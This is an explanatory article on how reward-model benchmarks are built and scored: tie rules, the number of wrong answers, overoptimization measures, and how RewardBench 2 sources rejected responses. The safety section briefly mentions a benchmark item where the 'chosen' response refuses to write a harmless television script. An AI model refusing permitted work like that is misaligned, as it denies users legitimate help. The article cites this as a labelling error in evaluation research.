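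If 8 of the 32 responses to a prompt are correct, picking at random from K of them is right 25% of the time, whatever K is. Chance accuracy therefore depends on the language model that wrote the responses. A perfect chooser is right whenever the K responses include a correct one, which happens 25% of the time at K = 1, 70% at K = 4 and always at K = 32. The reward model's accuracy normally lies between the two.

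Frick and colleagues reduce each curve to three numbers:

- The maximum score is the highest point on the curve.
- The end score is the value at K = 32.
- The squared error compares the correctness of the chosen response (1 or 0) with that of the best response in the draw, and averages the squared difference over all 32 values of K.

Since correctness is 1 or 0, the squared error is the rate of avoidable mistakes, meaning wrong choices when a right one was available.

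The maximum and the end score differ when a curve rises and then falls. If a reward model is right 40% of the time at K = 1, 55% at K = 8 and 45% at K = 32, its maximum score is 55% and its end score is 45%. Accuracy can fall because larger draws, though they contain more correct responses, are also more likely to contain a wrong one that the reward model badly overrates. Frick and colleagues saw many curves fall like this on MBPP-Plus, a set of Python programming problems. The maximum score doesn't reflect the fall, and a fixed four-response item can't show it because it tests only one value of K.

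The curves don't suit chatbot judges, which have trouble comparing 32 responses at once. For these judges, Frick and colleagues drew five pairs per prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect response, and reported pairwise accuracy.

*AceMath* reports a single point on a similar curve. Its benchmark has 64 solutions to each problem, written by eight language models. The reward model picks one of eight randomly drawn solutions, and its score is the share of problems solved, averaged over 100 draws. One reward model scores 95% on the easiest of the seven problem sets and 36% on the hardest. Much of that difference probably comes from how often the eight solutions include a correct one, so comparing two reward models on the same solutions is more informative than looking at one model's absolute score.

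### When scores tie

An ordinary reward model rarely produces ties because its scores have many decimal places, but a chatbot that rates responses from 1 to 10 often does. *IdeaReward* (2026), a paper on reward models for research ideas, measured how often 21 evaluators that score one response at a time gave both ideas in a comparison the same score. Tie rates often exceeded 40 to 60% for language models limited to whole-number ratings. The paper's own reward models, which give continuous scores, tied on about 1% of comparisons or fewer.

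With that many ties, the rule for scoring them can affect accuracy more than the judge's ability does. A judge that ties on half of all pairs and is right on 80% of the rest has a pairwise accuracy of 40% if ties count as errors, 65% if they earn half a point, and 80% if the benchmark leaves them out.

Strict accuracy makes the problem worse, because a single tie for the top score loses the item. On RewardMATH, most chatbot judges outside the GPT-4 family scored close to zero because, according to the project page, they gave all ten solutions the same rating. This is a real weakness, since a judge that can't separate right from wrong solutions is useless for choosing between them. But random scores would have earned 10%, and because strict accuracy counts ties as errors, a judge can score 0% without preferring wrong solutions.

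On RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues split the point between the responses that share the top rating, so a judge earns what it would get on average by breaking ties at random. Under the same rule, a judge that gave every RewardMATH solution the same rating would get 10% instead of 0%, correctly reflecting that its ratings carry no information.

Few results on RewardBench 2 (Malik et al.) depend on this rule. In the item-level results that the Stanford AIMS Lab hosts, only about 2% of entries are fractions. This is much lower than the tie rates in *IdeaReward*, presumably because most of the models in the RewardBench 2 results give continuous scores or choose one response directly.

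Reciprocal rank also needs a rule for ties. If all ten solutions have the same score, the correct one could be ranked anywhere from first to last, so its reciprocal rank could be anywhere from 1 to 0.1. Breaking ties at random gives 0.29 on average, the same as chance.

### Rating each response or picking the best

Malik and colleagues tried two prompts with generative models. When the model rated each of the four responses separately, it often produced ties. Prompting it to pick the best response instead rules out ties and lets it compare the four directly.

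Malik and colleagues report only the better result from the two prompts because good practice for prompting judges is still unsettled. This slightly favors generative models, since ordinary reward models get only one attempt. If the two prompts were equally good, and their overall scores each had a standard error of 1.1 points and were correlated at 0.5, the better score would be about 0.4 points too high on average. A half-point lead for a generative model over an ordinary one is therefore very weak evidence that the generative model is better.

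The benchmark currently uses the pick-the-best prompt unless the user asks for ratings, according to the project's instructions as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. The code always uses ratings for the Ties subset, where a prompt can have more than 20 responses.

The prompt also limits which scoring rules can be used. A judge that names only one winner doesn't rank the other three answers, so its average pairwise accuracy and reciprocal rank are unknown when it is wrong. Strict accuracy is the only one of the three rules that can always be computed for both prompts.

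### Scoring all the responses in one pass

Reward models have usually scored each response separately. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces a model that scores responses to questions about images and videos together. The model receives the question and all N responses as one text, with a marker between responses, and produces a score at the end of each response. Training raises the best response's score relative to all the others at once, which is the same as Bradley-Terry training when there are two responses.

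The researchers compared joint scoring, in which a model sees all the responses together, with separate scoring on two of their own benchmarks, where a model has to find the best of four responses. With one base model, joint scoring raised strict accuracy from 41.2% to 52.5% on images and from 37.6% to 47.1% on videos. With another, it raised strict accuracy from 49.6% to 58.8% on images and from 40.6% to 47.5% on videos. Results were less consistent on four pairwise benchmarks, where the first base model improved on all four but the second got worse on three. Joint scoring may therefore help more when there are more responses to compare, but the joint models also had a different training objective, which may explain some of the gain.

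Scoring four responses jointly was also up to 3.9 times as fast as scoring them separately, because the model processes the image or video once instead of four times.

When a joint reward model scores all of an item's responses together, each response's score can depend on the responses that come before it in the text, so adding a wrong answer might change the score of the right one. Yang and colleagues shuffled the order during training to prevent a preference for certain positions. Even so, a joint model's results on a four-response item don't determine how it would do on the three pairs separately, so a benchmark that reports both results would have to run the model on both formats. The probability formula that links pairwise and strict accuracy doesn't apply to joint models, because it assumes that the chosen response has the same score whatever it is compared with.

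### Items with several correct answers

The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model gives similar scores to equally good answers. For "Name a color of the rainbow", the model should score every correct color above every incorrect one, but it shouldn't score red much higher than green.

The score is a weighted combination of two conditions. The accuracy condition requires every correct answer to outscore every incorrect one. The margin condition requires the gap between the correct and incorrect groups to be larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers.

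Suppose a reward model scores the correct answers red, green and violet at 5.0, 4.6 and 4.1, and the incorrect answers brown and pink at 2.9 and 1.0. The lowest correct score is 1.2 above the highest incorrect one, and the correct scores differ by at most 0.9, so the model meets both conditions. If violet scored 3.2 instead, it would still beat brown, and the model would meet the accuracy condition. But it would fail the margin condition, because the gap between the groups would be only 0.3 while the correct scores would differ by up to 1.8.

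Random scores rarely satisfy the accuracy condition. The chance that every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one is 1 in 10 with three correct and two incorrect answers, and 1 in 3,432 with seven of each.

According to the leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, the margin condition rewards a model for separating right answers from wrong ones more strongly than it separates right answers from each other. This matters in training because if a reward model scores one right answer, red, far above another, green, a policy can get more reward by always saying red, and it gains less from learning to avoid the wrong answer, brown.

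Strict accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the margin condition also depends on their sizes. Adding 10 to every score or doubling them all doesn't affect either result, but stretching the top of the scale can make a model fail the margin condition without changing any rankings. Coarse whole-number ratings are an advantage under this condition, since a judge that gives every correct color a 10 and every wrong one a 3 easily meets both conditions. The model with the best overall score in Malik and colleagues' table gets 81.2 on Ties, whereas two generative models just below it get about 90.

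### Which rule gets the most out of an item?

A four-response item takes the same effort to write whichever scoring rule a benchmark uses. The most precise rule is the one with the highest information per item, which is the squared slope divided by the variance.

At d = 1 in the normal model, strict accuracy rises by 0.317 per unit of d and has a variance of 0.247, which gives 0.41 units of information per item. Average pairwise accuracy rises by only 0.220, but its variance is 0.098 after allowing for the correlation between the three pairs, so it gives 0.49 units. With 183 items, average pairwise accuracy would measure d as precisely as strict accuracy would with about 220. The difference is larger with ten responses, where average pairwise accuracy gives 0.69 units and strict accuracy gives 0.45.

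| Reward model (k = 4) | Strict accuracy | Reciprocal rank | Average pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (d = 0.5) | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Middling (d = 1) | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Strong (d = 2.5) | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Strict accuracy loses information because it treats ranking the best answer second and ranking it last as the same failure. This matters for a weak model, since fewer than half of its failures rank the best answer second. A strong model fails rarely, and about 80% of its failures rank the best answer second, so the other scoring rules add little information.

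Best-of-N sampling delivers only the top response, so what matters to users is how the mistakes are spread over the items as well as d. These figures therefore don't settle the matter. Suppose two reward models each get 30 of the 300 pairs wrong on 100 four-response items, so both have an average pairwise accuracy of 90%. The first makes all its mistakes on 10 items, where it ranks the correct response last. The second makes one mistake on each of 30 items. If users received the top-scoring response to each prompt, the first model would give them 10 wrong answers and the second 30. Strict accuracy is 90% for the first model and 70% for the second. Reciprocal rank differs less, at 92.5% and 85%.

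Average pairwise accuracy is more precise than strict accuracy, but it can measure the wrong thing. It is a reasonable choice for comparing weak models or for getting more out of a small set of items, especially if the models' mistakes are spread over the items in similar ways. Strict accuracy is closer to what matters when choosing a reward model for best-of-N sampling, and the loss of precision is small for the strong models that people are likely to choose. The argument for ignoring everything below first place is weaker in reinforcement learning, because the policy learns from the scores of ordinary responses as well as the best ones.

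## Experiments that vary the number of wrong answers and the scoring rule

Malik and colleagues changed the prompts, subjects and response sources between RewardBench and RewardBench 2, as well as adding wrong answers, so the 20-point fall in scores does not measure the effect of the extra wrong answers alone. In the normal model, a reward model that scores 95% on pairs scores 88% on four-response items, so the two extra wrong answers would account for about seven of the 20 points. For a reward model that scores 90% on pairs, they would account for about 12. To measure the effect directly, researchers have to keep the prompts and response sources the same and change only k.

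### RewardMATH and RewardBench on the same problems

RewardMATH came closer to such an experiment, because it and the mathematics part of RewardBench both use MATH500, a set of 500 high-school problems. But it changed three things at once: GPT-4 rewrote the human solutions step by step, the wrong solutions came from many models instead of one, and the number of wrong solutions per problem rose to nine.

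Reward models ranked very differently on RewardMATH than on RewardBench. According to the project page for *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, the small model Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b was near the top on RewardBench, but on RewardMATH it scored below the model that RewardBench ranked lowest. The page also reports that RewardMATH scores correlate strongly with the results of policies optimized with each reward model, while RewardBench scores hardly correlate with them. This is good evidence that RewardMATH is the better test, but not that the nine wrong answers are the reason.

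One of the three changes, the larger number of wrong answers, is easy to undo. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) draws one of the nine wrong solutions at random for each of RewardMATH's 483 problems, which brings chance accuracy back to 50%. Its judges that can use outside tools beat ordinary judges by a wider margin on these pairs than on RewardBench's mathematics pairs. Both tests have k = 2, so the number of wrong answers can't explain the difference.

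### Adding wrong answers from the same pool

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, separated the three changes. The team, most of whom had worked on RewardMATH, built 16 versions of a MATH500 test that differ in who wrote the correct and incorrect solutions, how many of each there are, and the scoring rule. They ran 14 reward models on each version, including nine ordinary reward models and five process reward models, which score every step of a solution.

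The table gives strict accuracy in percent for five of the models. The "RewardBench layout" column compares a human solution with one from a GPT-4 version without RLHF. In the other columns, GPT-4o has rewritten the human solution, and the wrong solutions are drawn at random from a pool of more than ten language models. The figures in parentheses are the normal model's predictions, based on the score with one wrong answer.

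| Reward model | RewardBench layout, k = 2 | Mixed pool, k = 2 | Mixed pool, k = 4 | Mixed pool, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 66.4 | 88.9 | 74.4 (76) | 59.4 (58) |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 94.9 | 75.1 | 55.1 (54) | 37.3 (33) |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8 | 68.9 | 43.1 (46) | 20.1 (25) |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 79.9 | 62.6 | 37.9 (38) | 17.0 (19) |
| Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b | 95.1 | 50.6 | 21.4 (26) | 7.0 (10) |

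The predictions are surprisingly accurate, missing by about two percentage points on average at k = 4 and three at k = 10 across all 14 reward models. That is not much more than the sampling error of a score on 500 problems. Strict accuracy could in theory have been far from the predictions, but here the wrong answers were drawn at random from one pool, as the normal model assumes. The largest miss was for Math-Shepherd, a process reward model. It scored the correct answer above a single wrong answer only 48% of the time, but above all nine wrong answers 16% of the time, compared with a prediction of 9%.

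Oasst's drop in accuracy has little to do with the number of wrong answers, since it fell from 95.1% to 50.6% while k stayed at 2. When Kim and colleagues replaced only the human solution and kept the GPT-4 wrong answer, accuracy fell to 20.2%. The human solutions average 219 tokens (word pieces) and the machine-written ones 407, so Oasst had apparently been scoring the shorter solution higher. At k = 10, Oasst scores 7.0% and RewardBench's lowest-ranked model scores 7.2%. Both scores are below chance, and they differ by one problem in 500.

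### How γ measures overoptimization

A lower score isn't necessarily a more informative one. Kim and colleagues wanted to know which version of the test best predicts what happens when someone relies on the reward model, so they compared each version with a measure they call γ (gamma), the degree of overoptimization. They calculate it in five steps:

1. A language model writes 1,024 solutions to every problem.
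2. The reward model picks its favorite from n of these solutions, for values of n up to 1,024, and the researchers record how often the pick is correct.
3. They plot the results against x = √KL, where KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n. KL is a standard measure of how far selection has moved the output from what the language model normally writes. It is 0 at n = 1 and 5.93 at n = 1,024.
4. They fit a curve of the form x(α − βx), which can rise and then fall, to the gain in accuracy.
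5. They fit another such curve to the gain when the true reward picks the solution, and compare the areas under the two.

If f is the curve for the true reward and g the curve for the reward model, then

γ = ∫ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫ f(x) dx

with both integrals running from zero to the largest x. If perfect selection has an area of 10 under its curve and the reward model has an area of 4, γ is 0.6. A reward model that always picks as well as the truth has γ = 0, and one that never improves on a random pick has γ = 1.

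The true reward can be either correctness, which the paper calls the oracle reward, or the score from a strong reward model used as a substitute. The figures below use correctness and are based on solutions by MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, a language model specialized in mathematics, unless Llama 3 8B is named. Llama 3 8B is the general-purpose model that served as a second policy.

γ can be high even if the policy doesn't improve and then get worse, the pattern that the name "overoptimization" suggests. Oasst has a γ of 0.994 because its picks hardly improve. The best reward model, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, has a γ of 0.416. γ measures almost the same thing as best-of-N accuracy. The scores that Kim and colleagues list for the 14 models give an r² of 0.99 between γ and accuracy at N = 64, where r² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for.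 A benchmark requires much less computation than γ, which takes more than 500,000 scored solutions for each reward model.

### One, three and nine wrong answers

The r² between benchmark scores and γ is 0.820 with one wrong answer from the mixed pool, 0.915 with three, and 0.936 with nine. With Llama 3 8B, the rise is steeper, from 0.601 to 0.740 to 0.804.

The next table adds two versions with three correct and three incorrect solutions. In these versions, strict accuracy requires every correct solution to outscore every incorrect one, which happens 5% of the time with random scores. Kim and colleagues report the figures for γ, and the last two columns are calculated from the scores they list for each reward model. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

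| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | Scoring rule | r² with γ | r² with best-of-64 accuracy | r² with accuracy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Strict | 0.820 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 3 | Strict | 0.915 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 9 | Strict | 0.936 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3 | Strict | 0.943 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 3 | Average pairwise | 0.892 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

Fourteen reward models are too few to distinguish an r² of 0.915 from one of 0.936. The 95% confidence interval for 0.936 runs from about 0.81 to 0.98. A paired comparison is more sensitive, since the same models were scored on every version of the test. Williams's test, which compares two correlations that share a variable, gives a p-value of about 0.4 for three wrong answers against nine. The p-value for one against three is about 0.002, so the benefit of going from one wrong answer to three is probably real.

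Two of the process reward models are much better than the other models and could have produced the pattern alone. Without them, the three figures fall to 0.66, 0.81 and 0.88, but they still rise with the number of wrong answers. The pattern also holds for best-of-64 accuracy on 390 problems from the Chinese college entrance exam, which aren't in the benchmark. There, r² rises from 0.67 with one wrong answer to 0.83 with nine. The 14 models include several close relatives, such as two sizes of InternLM2, so they provide less information than 14 unrelated models would.

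### More comparisons or a different question?

Pairwise scores contain little sampling noise, so a test with nine wrong answers, which makes nine times as many comparisons, can't be much more predictive just because it reduces that noise. With 500 problems, a pairwise score has a standard error of about two points, while the standard deviation across the 14 reward models is 14 points, so sampling noise makes up about 2% of the variance. When Kim and colleagues drew a different random wrong answer for each problem, r² was 0.819 instead of 0.820.

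The scoring rule makes a larger difference. Average pairwise accuracy over nine wrong answers estimates the same quantity as accuracy against one random wrong answer, but more precisely, and its r² with γ is 0.854. Extra precision therefore explains about 0.03 of the rise in r² from 0.820 to 0.936, and the switch to the strict rule explains about 0.08. Under the strict rule, the correct answer must beat the best of nine wrong answers rather than a typical one, which is closer to what best-of-N sampling requires.

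The figure of 0.854 has a small problem. In the paper's list of individual scores, the column for the average over nine comparisons gives Skywork-Reward 42.7%, although it wins 68.9% of single comparisons against answers from the same pool. The column probably contains mean reciprocal ranks instead. If so, reciprocal rank, which gives partial credit for second place, does nearly as well as strict accuracy, with an r² of 0.93.

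Strict accuracy also does better with three correct and three incorrect solutions, at 0.943 against 0.892. With 14 models, that gap alone could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.25), but strict accuracy also does better for Llama 3 8B in both layouts, at 0.804 against 0.637 with nine wrong answers and 0.841 against 0.711 with three. Average pairwise accuracy measures d more precisely, but d alone doesn't determine how well a reward model does in best-of-N sampling.

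### Who wrote the answers

The number of wrong answers mattered less than their source. These four versions all have k = 2, and the figures are r² with γ:

| Correct solution | Wrong solution from GPT-4 without RLHF | Wrong solution from the mixed pool |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a human | 0.032 | 0.252 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | 0.179 | 0.820 |

Changing only the correct solutions or only the incorrect ones helps a little, because the two sets still differ in length and style. Changing both takes the test from useless to good, with a rise from 0.032 to 0.820. That rise is about seven times as large as the further gain from going to nine wrong answers, so most of RewardMATH's advantage over RewardBench probably came from its new solutions rather than its larger k.

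A mixed pool also did better than any single source of wrong answers when GPT-4o had rewritten the correct solution. The choice of single source made a large difference, with an r² of 0.497 for Gemma 2 27B and between 0.683 and 0.752 for the three other models, including Mixtral. Mixing no longer had this advantage when humans wrote the correct solutions. Two of the four single sources then gave 0.285 and 0.329, both above the mixed pool's 0.252, though all of these are poor.

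### Three copies of one mistake

Three rejected answers help only if they differ from one another. Kim and colleagues tried a version in which all three were the same GPT-4o solution, written in RM-Bench's three styles. Its r² with γ was 0.214, compared with 0.915 when the three answers came from different models. The answers from different models were almost five times as diverse as the restyled ones, as measured by their embeddings.

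The two versions also differ in that GPT-4o wrote all the restyled answers, and the paper notes that the model's artificially incorrect solutions tend to be wordy. The wrong answers may have been bad test material regardless of their number. A version with one GPT-4o wrong answer in a single style would have settled this, but none of the 16 versions has that design.

Restyling the correct solutions as well, to make RM-Bench's full grid of nine pairs, raised r² to 0.408. The grid pairs some long answers with short ones, so Kim and colleagues also tried only the three pairs in which both answers had the same style. That lowered r² to 0.340, which suggests that differences in length didn't cause the grid's low r². Replacing the restyled wrong answers with three from the mixed pool raised r² to 0.678, and taking the correct solutions from the pool too raised it to 0.892.

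### Why the best predictor of γ is not the best predictor of PPO

γ comes from best-of-N sampling, and reinforcement learning uses a reward model differently. Kim and colleagues trained MetaMATH-Mistral-7B with PPO using ten of the reward models, and Llama 3 8B using nine. γ predicted the results reasonably well, with an r² above 0.7.

The test designs ranked differently, however, when compared by their correlation with accuracy after PPO instead of with γ. For MetaMATH, strict accuracy with three correct and three incorrect solutions had the highest r² with γ, 0.943, but an r² of only 0.74 with accuracy after PPO. Average pairwise accuracy on the same solutions had a lower r² with γ but a higher one, 0.83, with accuracy after PPO. Across all 16 designs, the correlation with accuracy after PPO rose along with the correlation with γ, then fell for the designs that correlated most strongly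 with γ.

They explain the fall with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They argue that a benchmark designed only to match γ could fit one way of using reward models and fail at others. Their more specific reason is that strict accuracy tests whether the reward model ranks the right answers highest, while PPO needs a steady learning signal more than a perfect ranking.

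The specific reason is more convincing than the appeal to Goodhart's law. The researchers compared 16 ready-made designs and did not optimize any benchmark against γ. Since γ nearly duplicates best-of-N accuracy, the designs that matched γ best were those that suit best-of-N sampling.

The reversal is also uncertain. The ten MetaMATH policies have accuracies between 26.0% and 30.2%, and each score has a standard error of 2.0 points. Comparisons between the policies are more precise than those standard errors suggest, because all ten answered the same problems, but not precise enough to make small differences in r² meaningful. Williams's test of the difference between 0.74 and 0.83 gives a p-value of about 0.3. With Llama 3 8B the average rule is ahead again, but only by 0.82 to 0.79, and seven of the nine reward models in that comparison were also in the first group.

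A larger k also does not appear to help predict PPO results. For MetaMATH, r² falls from 0.73 with one wrong answer to 0.67 with nine, while for Llama it rises from 0.62 to 0.68.

These results all come from mathematics, where correctness is clear and wrong answers are easy to collect. Kim and colleagues also tested their method on code and safety, using nine reward models and applying the average rule to three correct and three incorrect responses from several language models. In code, it predicted best-of-16 results better than RewardBench or RM-Bench did. In safety, the rank correlation was above 0.6, but r² was not statistically significant. These tests compare whole benchmarks, so they support the method but don't show how much the number of responses contributed.

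### Reward models with flipped labels

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used a more artificial setup that gave them more control. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They then treated each reward model in turn as the truth and the other nine as imperfect versions of it. This gave them 90 pairs in which they knew the "true" reward of every response.

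For each pair they trained one policy with the imperfect reward model and another with the true one, and calculated

(true reward of the first policy − starting reward) / (true reward of the second policy − starting reward)

A ratio of 1 means that the imperfect reward model did no harm, and 0 means that training with it achieved nothing. The experiments tested how well a reward model's accuracy on a test set predicts this ratio. On the original RewardBench pairs, the rank correlation between the two was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO.

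Wen and colleagues then tested five responses per prompt instead of two. They compared every response with every other, so five responses gave ten pairs. The correlation rose slightly, from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-N sampling and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. It also varied less. Over 64 random choices of responses, its standard deviation fell from 0.039 to 0.015 for best-of-N sampling and from 0.047 to 0.018 for PPO. A single benchmark built with five responses per prompt is therefore less likely to have an unusually low correlation by chance.

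The scoring rule made almost no difference here. With five responses, average pairwise accuracy, a version of reciprocal rank, several measures of rank agreement and a measure of how much true reward the top pick gains all had correlations between 0.65 and 0.69. The only rule that did badly, at 0.17 and 0.06, measured how well calibrated the reward model's confidence is. Kim and colleagues found larger differences between rules, but their 14 reward models came from different developers and made different kinds of mistakes. Any sensible rule is likely to rank reward models in the same order if they differ only in the number of flipped labels.

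### More responses or more prompts

Five responses per prompt require more resources than two, so Wen and colleagues also compared test sets with the same total number of responses. Test sets with fewer prompts and more responses to each generally predicted the outcome better. This advantage shrank as the test sets grew, probably because the correlation was approaching its upper limit.

This is compatible with the earlier calculation from the normal model, in which pairs from separate prompts were usually the best use of a fixed number of responses, because the two cases count different comparisons. Ten responses make five pairs, or two best-of-5 items with four comparisons each. If the designer knows the full ranking of the five responses to each prompt, the same ten responses give 20 comparisons. Wen and colleagues had full rankings because a reward model supplied the ground truth. A benchmark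 that labels only the correct response can't be used to compare the wrong ones with each other.

Full rankings take effort when people provide them, so the researchers ran another version with a fixed number of human-style judgments. They simulated annotators who sometimes choose the worse response, following the Bradley-Terry formula, and used a sorting algorithm to rank the responses from those choices. More responses per prompt still helped best-of-N sampling, but when the number of judgments was small, the benefit shrank quickly as the number of responses grew. PPO did not benefit significantly. That is about what one would expect, since seven comparisons are enough to sort five responses and the ranking yields only ten pairs.

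The details of reinforcement learning mattered more than the number of wrong answers or the scoring rule. PPO usually includes a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. In one set of runs, raising this penalty from 0 to 0.05 increased the correlation between accuracy and PPO results from 0.48 to 0.67, whereas going from two responses to five had increased it by only 0.03.

### The rank of the responses

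Wen and colleagues found no consistent advantage in testing a reward model on responses from the language model it will be used with. Their policy was Llama 3 8B. For best-of-N sampling, a test with only Llama responses had a correlation of 0.644, the lowest of four single-source tests, while a test with responses from Vicuna 7B, an older model, had 0.703. RewardBench's original responses, which came from several sources, did better than all four, with 0.753. For PPO, the Llama responses came first, with 0.648.

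The quality of the responses had a larger effect. Wen and colleagues ranked many responses to each prompt by true reward, divided them into groups and took the chosen and rejected responses from different groups. The most predictive tests for best-of-N sampling paired a middling chosen response with a poor rejected one, while those for PPO paired a very good chosen response with a middling rejected one. They suggest that PPO pushes the policy further, so more of the responses the reward model scores are very good, and its scores have to be reliable there.

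This is consistent with the finding that the source of the answers matters. Kim and colleagues got their worst results when the correct and incorrect solutions came from different kinds of writers. In the single-source tests here, the same language model wrote both, so a reward model couldn't tell them apart by writing style.

The effect of rank also suggests that a designer who can find a strong wrong answer directly may need fewer wrong answers, because under strict accuracy the strongest one usually decides the item.

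## How the wrong answers are produced and chosen

Designers can get tempting wrong answers by collecting mistakes that language models make without being told to. They can also instruct a model to make mistakes, have it answer a slightly different question, use a program to find responses that break an instruction, or collect responses from models with weak safety training.

RewardBench 2 uses all of these methods. The last column of the table gives the median score of the 21 models in Malik and colleagues' main table.

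| Subset | Where the three wrong answers come from | What checks them | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise Instruction Following | A model tries to obey a constraint and fails | A program, then a person | 45.0 |
| Mathematics | Models try to solve the problem and fail | A majority vote, a language model, then a person | 70.5 |
| Factuality | Models make mistakes, some of them on instruction | Two language models, with spot checks | 76.2 |
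| Safety | Models help with requests they should refuse | GPT-4o with written criteria, then a person | 92.2 |
| Focus | A model answers an altered version of the question | A person checks the method, not every item | 94.2 |

The subsets cover different subjects, so the table can't show how much of the difference in scores comes from how the designers obtained the wrong answers.

### Natural and induced errors

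The Factuality subset allows a cleaner comparison of natural and induced errors, because Malik and colleagues built versions with only natural errors, only induced errors, and both. The natural errors are mistakes in ordinary answers to the questions. The induced errors come from answers collected with a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) that asked for subtle factual errors. One answer about cricket invents a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes.

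The version with only natural errors was the hardest. Malik and colleagues suggest that reward models are good at noticing errors made on purpose. A likely reason is that a natural mistake is something a language model found plausible, and a reward model built from a similar language model may find it plausible too. But using only natural errors left too few items, so the final subset combines 213 natural and 269 induced ones. (These add up to seven more than the 475 items in the published subset.)

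*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast in models that judge answers to questions about images. GPT-4.1 picked the correct answer only 56% of the time when the same model wrote both short answers and made its own mistake in one. When the researchers inserted a logical fallacy into a good answer, GPT-4.1 preferred the original 97% of the time. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the researchers inserted the fallacies into answers to easier questions and left the final result correct.

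A small edit to a correct answer can produce a very easy pair. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), every scoring method ranked an image caption above a copy with a single inserted error at least 93% of the time. The margins were small, at 0.3 to 1.1 standard deviations of the scores for that image. A small margin is enough because the two captions share almost all their text, so anything else that raises or lowers one score does the same to the other. In the normal model, a margin of half a standard deviation gives a pairwise accuracy of 64% if the two scores are independent and 94% if their correlation is 0.95.

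Induced errors are still useful for testing a particular weakness or when natural errors are rare. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines natural and induced errors in Plan-RewardBench, a pairwise benchmark of trajectories, the complete records of an AI agent's messages and tool use. About 70% of the trajectories are natural, 22% are edited versions and 8% contain errors inserted by fixed rules, such as a wrong budget figure.

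### Answers to the wrong question

For the Focus subset, a language model slightly rewrites the user's question, and answers to the rewritten versions become the rejected responses. For example, one user asked for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The rejected responses discuss the bombings' effects on international relations, the environment and American public opinion. Each could be a good answer to a different question, so a reward model has to compare the response with the prompt instead of judging the writing alone.

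Most leading models do well on Focus, but their scores depend on their training data. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model on two different preference datasets. The best model trained on the Skywork data scored 93.7 on Focus, and the best one trained on the Tulu data scored 71.3. The order was reversed on Factuality, where Skywork scored 62.9 and Tulu 74.3. A type of wrong answer may therefore look easy on today's leaderboard only because many of the leading models had similar training data.

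### Unsafe answers

Unlike with the hardest subjects, Malik and colleagues had trouble finding bad responses for safety items, because almost all recent language models refused the requests they were supposed to refuse. They widened the pool to 12 models, including very small ones and dolphin-2.0-mistral-7b, which they chose for its low safety. They also used system prompts to get unsafe answers from safer models.

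In their example, a user wants a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. The chosen response refuses, and the three rejected ones start listing parts. A reward model could pass this item by preferring refusals, without judging whether the refusal is a good one. The same preference would help it on a few wrongly labelled items, such as one in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) where the chosen response refuses to write a harmless television script.

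Plan-RewardBench has harder safety items than RewardBench 2, even though each has only one rejected response. Some of the rejected trajectories also contain a refusal, but it is weak or comes after the agent has started to help. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scores 96.4% on safety in RewardBench 2 but only 58.5% on these pairs, where chance is 50%. QRM-Gemma-2-27B falls from 95.8% to 54.9%. With 51 pairs, both Plan-RewardBench scores have a standard error of about seven points, so neither is clearly above chance.

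Long agent records are harder to judge than single answers. The rejected safety trajectories are also much longer on average than the chosen ones, which could mislead a reward model that favors length. Even so, an item with three obviously unsafe responses can apparently be easier than an item with one unsafe response that resembles a good refusal.

### Four responses from the same model

One prompt in Precise Instruction Following asks for the root meaning of "politics", with an emoji at the end of every sentence. A short program checks whether each response meets the constraint.

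A response can obey the constraint and still be poor. If a weak model put an emoji after every sentence of a confused answer, and a strong model forgot one emoji in an excellent answer, it would be unclear which response was better. Malik and colleagues take all four responses to a prompt from the same language model, so the responses are of roughly similar quality and the right choice depends on which one obeys the constraint. They also dropped constraints that tended to ruin the answer, such as making each word start with the next letter of the alphabet, and checked by hand that obeying the constraint hadn't made the chosen response worse.

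Using a single model removes other clues too. *JudgeBench* (2024), a pairwise benchmark for language models that act as judges, takes both responses in a pair from the same model. Its correct responses average 562 tokens and its incorrect ones 561, so a judge gets no advantage from preferring long or short answers.

Malik and colleagues tested the same rule on Factuality by comparing items whose four responses came from one model with items that mixed models at random. They found no clear difference in difficulty, and reward models' scores under the two methods correlated above 0.85. The choice of method was therefore unlikely to reorder the leaderboard completely, though individual models could still change rank. They chose random mixing to match most of the other subsets.

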